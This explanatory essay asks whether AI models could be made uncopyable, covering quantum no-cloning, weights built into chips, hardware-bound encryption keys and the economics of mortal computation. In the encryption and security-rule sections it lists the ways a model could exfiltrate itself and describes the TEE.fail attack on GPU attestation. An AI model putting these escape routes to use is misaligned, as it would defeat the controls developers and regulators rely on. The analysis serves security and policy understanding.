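Quantum physics is the only case here in which a law of nature forbids copying. A quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. Suppose a machine could copy both basic states, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so it would turn the combination into

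a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two separate copies of the combination would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two agree only if a or b is zero, so no machine can copy every possible state. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement gives only 0 or 1 and destroys the combination.

This does not protect today's quantum models from being copied. Training them adjusts ordinary numbers, such as the angle by which a component shifts a light wave, and a developer can save these in a file. The chips that Bashir and colleagues simulated work this way, which is why the shared settings transferred to other chips. The difficulty they studied came from manufacturing differences, which affect all kinds of optical chips.

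The no-cloning theorem would matter if a future model stored what it had learned in a quantum memory whose state nobody could describe. Even then, a developer who had recorded how the state was produced might be able to produce it again. If that meant repeating the whole training run, each new instance would cost as much as the first.

### Models fixed in silicon

In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas introduced a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. The chip can be very fast because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. In principle, one chip could instead run 1,700 instances at 10 tokens a second each, although memory for their contexts may run out first.

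When a model is fixed in a chip's silicon, the owner can't load a different model onto the chip or send the model to another machine over a network. The manufacturer duplicates the model by making more chips. But these limits apply only to the chip. The developer still has the original file, and anyone can download it if the model is open-weight, so the model can also run on ordinary GPUs.

Building a model into a chip may even increase the number of instances, because it makes each one cheaper to run. But the chip goes out of date. Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a new model into a chip, and prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly. Size is another limit. If each chip held 8 billion weights, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips.

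These chips would be of little use to a model trying to copy itself, since each can run only the model built into it. But a developer that found a dangerous fault in the built-in model could not correct the weights in chips it had already sold. Taalas's chip accepts small adapters, which might repair some faults if the owner agreed to install them.

### Encrypted weights and hardware-bound keys

A developer can also restrict copying on ordinary digital hardware by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved chips. Each chip uses its own secret to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running. The developer's server checks this statement before sending the key. The chip then decrypts the weights in a protected part of its memory, where other programs, and ideally even the machine's owner, can't read them.

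Nvidia has offered this kind of protection in its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Some other chips derive their secret from tiny random differences between their transistors. This is the same manufacturing variation that Hinton's mortal computers use to store what a model has learned, but here it identifies the chip.

A thief can still copy the encrypted file but can't use it. The developer can start another copy at any time by approving one more chip. To move itself to an outside machine, a model would have to steal the key, trick the server into approving that machine, or read its own weights from protected memory.

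A weakness in one part can defeat the whole protection. In October 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000. With physical access to a server, they extracted secrets from its processor that could also be used to falsely pass the checks on Nvidia GPUs. A thief may need to succeed only once, because decrypted weights taken from one machine are an ordinary file that can be copied.

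### What copying is worth

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the developer runs a million instances of the model. Training then costs $1,000 per instance. If each instance needed its own training run at the same price, the total would be $1,000 trillion, or about nine times the world's annual output. An uncopyable model would have to be a million times cheaper to train to match the copyable one on training costs.

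Distillation would not close this gap by itself. Even if teaching each new device cost only 1% of the original training run, that would be $10 million per device, or $10 trillion for a million devices. Büchel and colleagues used less than 1% of the original number of tokens for their extra training, but they started from copied weights, which a mortal device wouldn't have.

Cheaper hardware and electricity could make up part of the difference. Let T be the cost of training the copyable model, n the number of instances, and R the cost of running one of them for its lifetime. Let t and r be the costs of training and running one uncopyable device that does the same work. The uncopyable device is cheaper when

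t < T/n + (R − r)

The lowest rent for an H100 in Palisade's study of self-copying is $2.50 an hour. At that rate, an instance with a GPU to itself costs about $110,000 over five years. Even if the uncopyable device cost nothing to make or run, its owner could therefore spend at most about $111,000 on training it, which is about 9,000 times less than $1 billion.

But few instances need a whole GPU. DeepSeek's servers ran almost 90 streams of text on each GPU, which reduces the rent per stream to about $1,250 over five years. The limit on training cost then falls to about $2,250 per device, so training would have to become more than 400,000 times cheaper. A very fast uncopyable device could also lower its cost per user by serving many users in turn.

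The formula leaves out two other drawbacks of training each device separately. A developer would have to test a million devices one by one, whereas copies of a file behave alike, so tests on one copy apply to all the others. And although a million devices could learn at the same time, the first customer would still have to wait for them to finish, while copies of a file are ready within hours.

The argument depends on training being expensive. Steven Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI comes to about 68 days of training on a single GPU. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost between $1,600 and $3,300, close to the $1,000 per instance in the example. If he is right, uncopyable hardware would have only a small disadvantage in training costs, and a modest saving elsewhere could outweigh it.

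### What could outweigh it

Hinton argued for mortal computation mainly because it could save energy. The possible saving in money is small. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses at most about $3,000 worth of electricity in five years, less than 3% of the $110,000 rent. Energy matters more in a phone, a robot or an implant, where the battery and heat limit what a model can do, and in a data centre that can't get more power at any price.

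Hardware that ties a model to one device would have to outperform analogue chips that run copyable models, as well as GPUs. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analogue in-memory chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, for models that fit on them. Büchel and colleagues cite gains of up to a thousandfold over recent GPUs for mixtures of experts, if manufacturers can stack the memory cells in three dimensions. Momeni and colleagues report an estimated gain of about a hundredfold for optical hardware, which could rise to between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times for much larger models because each multiplication needs less light energy as the calculations get longer. None of these gains requires tying a model to one device.

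The gears to ascension similarly argued in 2023 that most of the benefit Hinton imagines comes from computing where the weights are stored. A commenter had doubted that mortal hardware would be widely useful unless it were several orders of magnitude cheaper. Momeni and colleagues similarly think that analogue hardware in general will have to be thousands or even millions of times more energy-efficient than digital electronics to succeed commercially, because the industry has invested so much in digital chips.

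Security rules could also tie a model to its machine. A government that feared stolen or escaping models could require dangerous ones to run only on hardware that prevents anyone from copying what they have learned. This would prevent theft over a network and self-exfiltration, but a single fire could destroy a billion-dollar model. Encryption keys bound to the hardware offer much of the same protection and still allow backups. Regulators would probably prefer them unless attackers kept breaking them.

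Uncopyable hardware would be hardest to avoid if it could do something that digital systems can't. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require computation that is inseparable from its physical basis, as it is in living things. Progress in AI so far gives little support to this, because digital models have kept gaining abilities without such computation, and no device that relies on it has matched them at any demanding task.

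Kleiner makes the related argument that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. He assumes that some conscious animals can't run computer programs. By his definition, anything that can perform a program's computation must also be able to perform the program's basic instructions. These animals can't perform those instructions, so the computation behind their consciousness is not a program. One could object that two systems may do the same computation by different basic steps. The argument is also about experience, not ability. Kleiner leaves open whether digital computers could reproduce a mortal computation.

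### The brain as an example

The human brain shows that general intelligence need not be copyable. It runs on about 20 watts and learns throughout life, but no one can transfer what a person knows to another brain except by teaching. An engineered system could in principle have the same strengths and limits, so future AI systems won't necessarily be as easy to copy as present models.

But the brain doesn't show that intelligence has to be uncopyable. Evolution had no way to write one animal's memories into another's brain, so copyable brains never competed with uncopyable ones. Evolution did copy what it could, since each child inherits a genome shaped by billions of years of selection, and only what the parents learned during their lives is lost. Engineers can choose either design, and on the figures above, choosing the uncopyable one would mean giving up a great deal of money.

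AI systems that can't be copied could still be numerous. There are more than eight billion human brains, each trained separately, and factories could produce artificial devices much faster than people raise children. The number of systems would depend on how fast factories could build them and how long each took to learn. A developer could not turn one trained system into a million overnight, so people would have time to notice the growth. To survive elsewhere, a system would have to train a successor, which takes longer than sending a file and is easier to detect.

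An uncopyable system might also soon lose its advantage. If one such device developed a valuable skill, its owner could record its answers and use them to train a digital model. The digital model might need more energy and lack some of the device's skill, but once it was good enough to sell, its owner could run as many copies as the supply of chips allowed.
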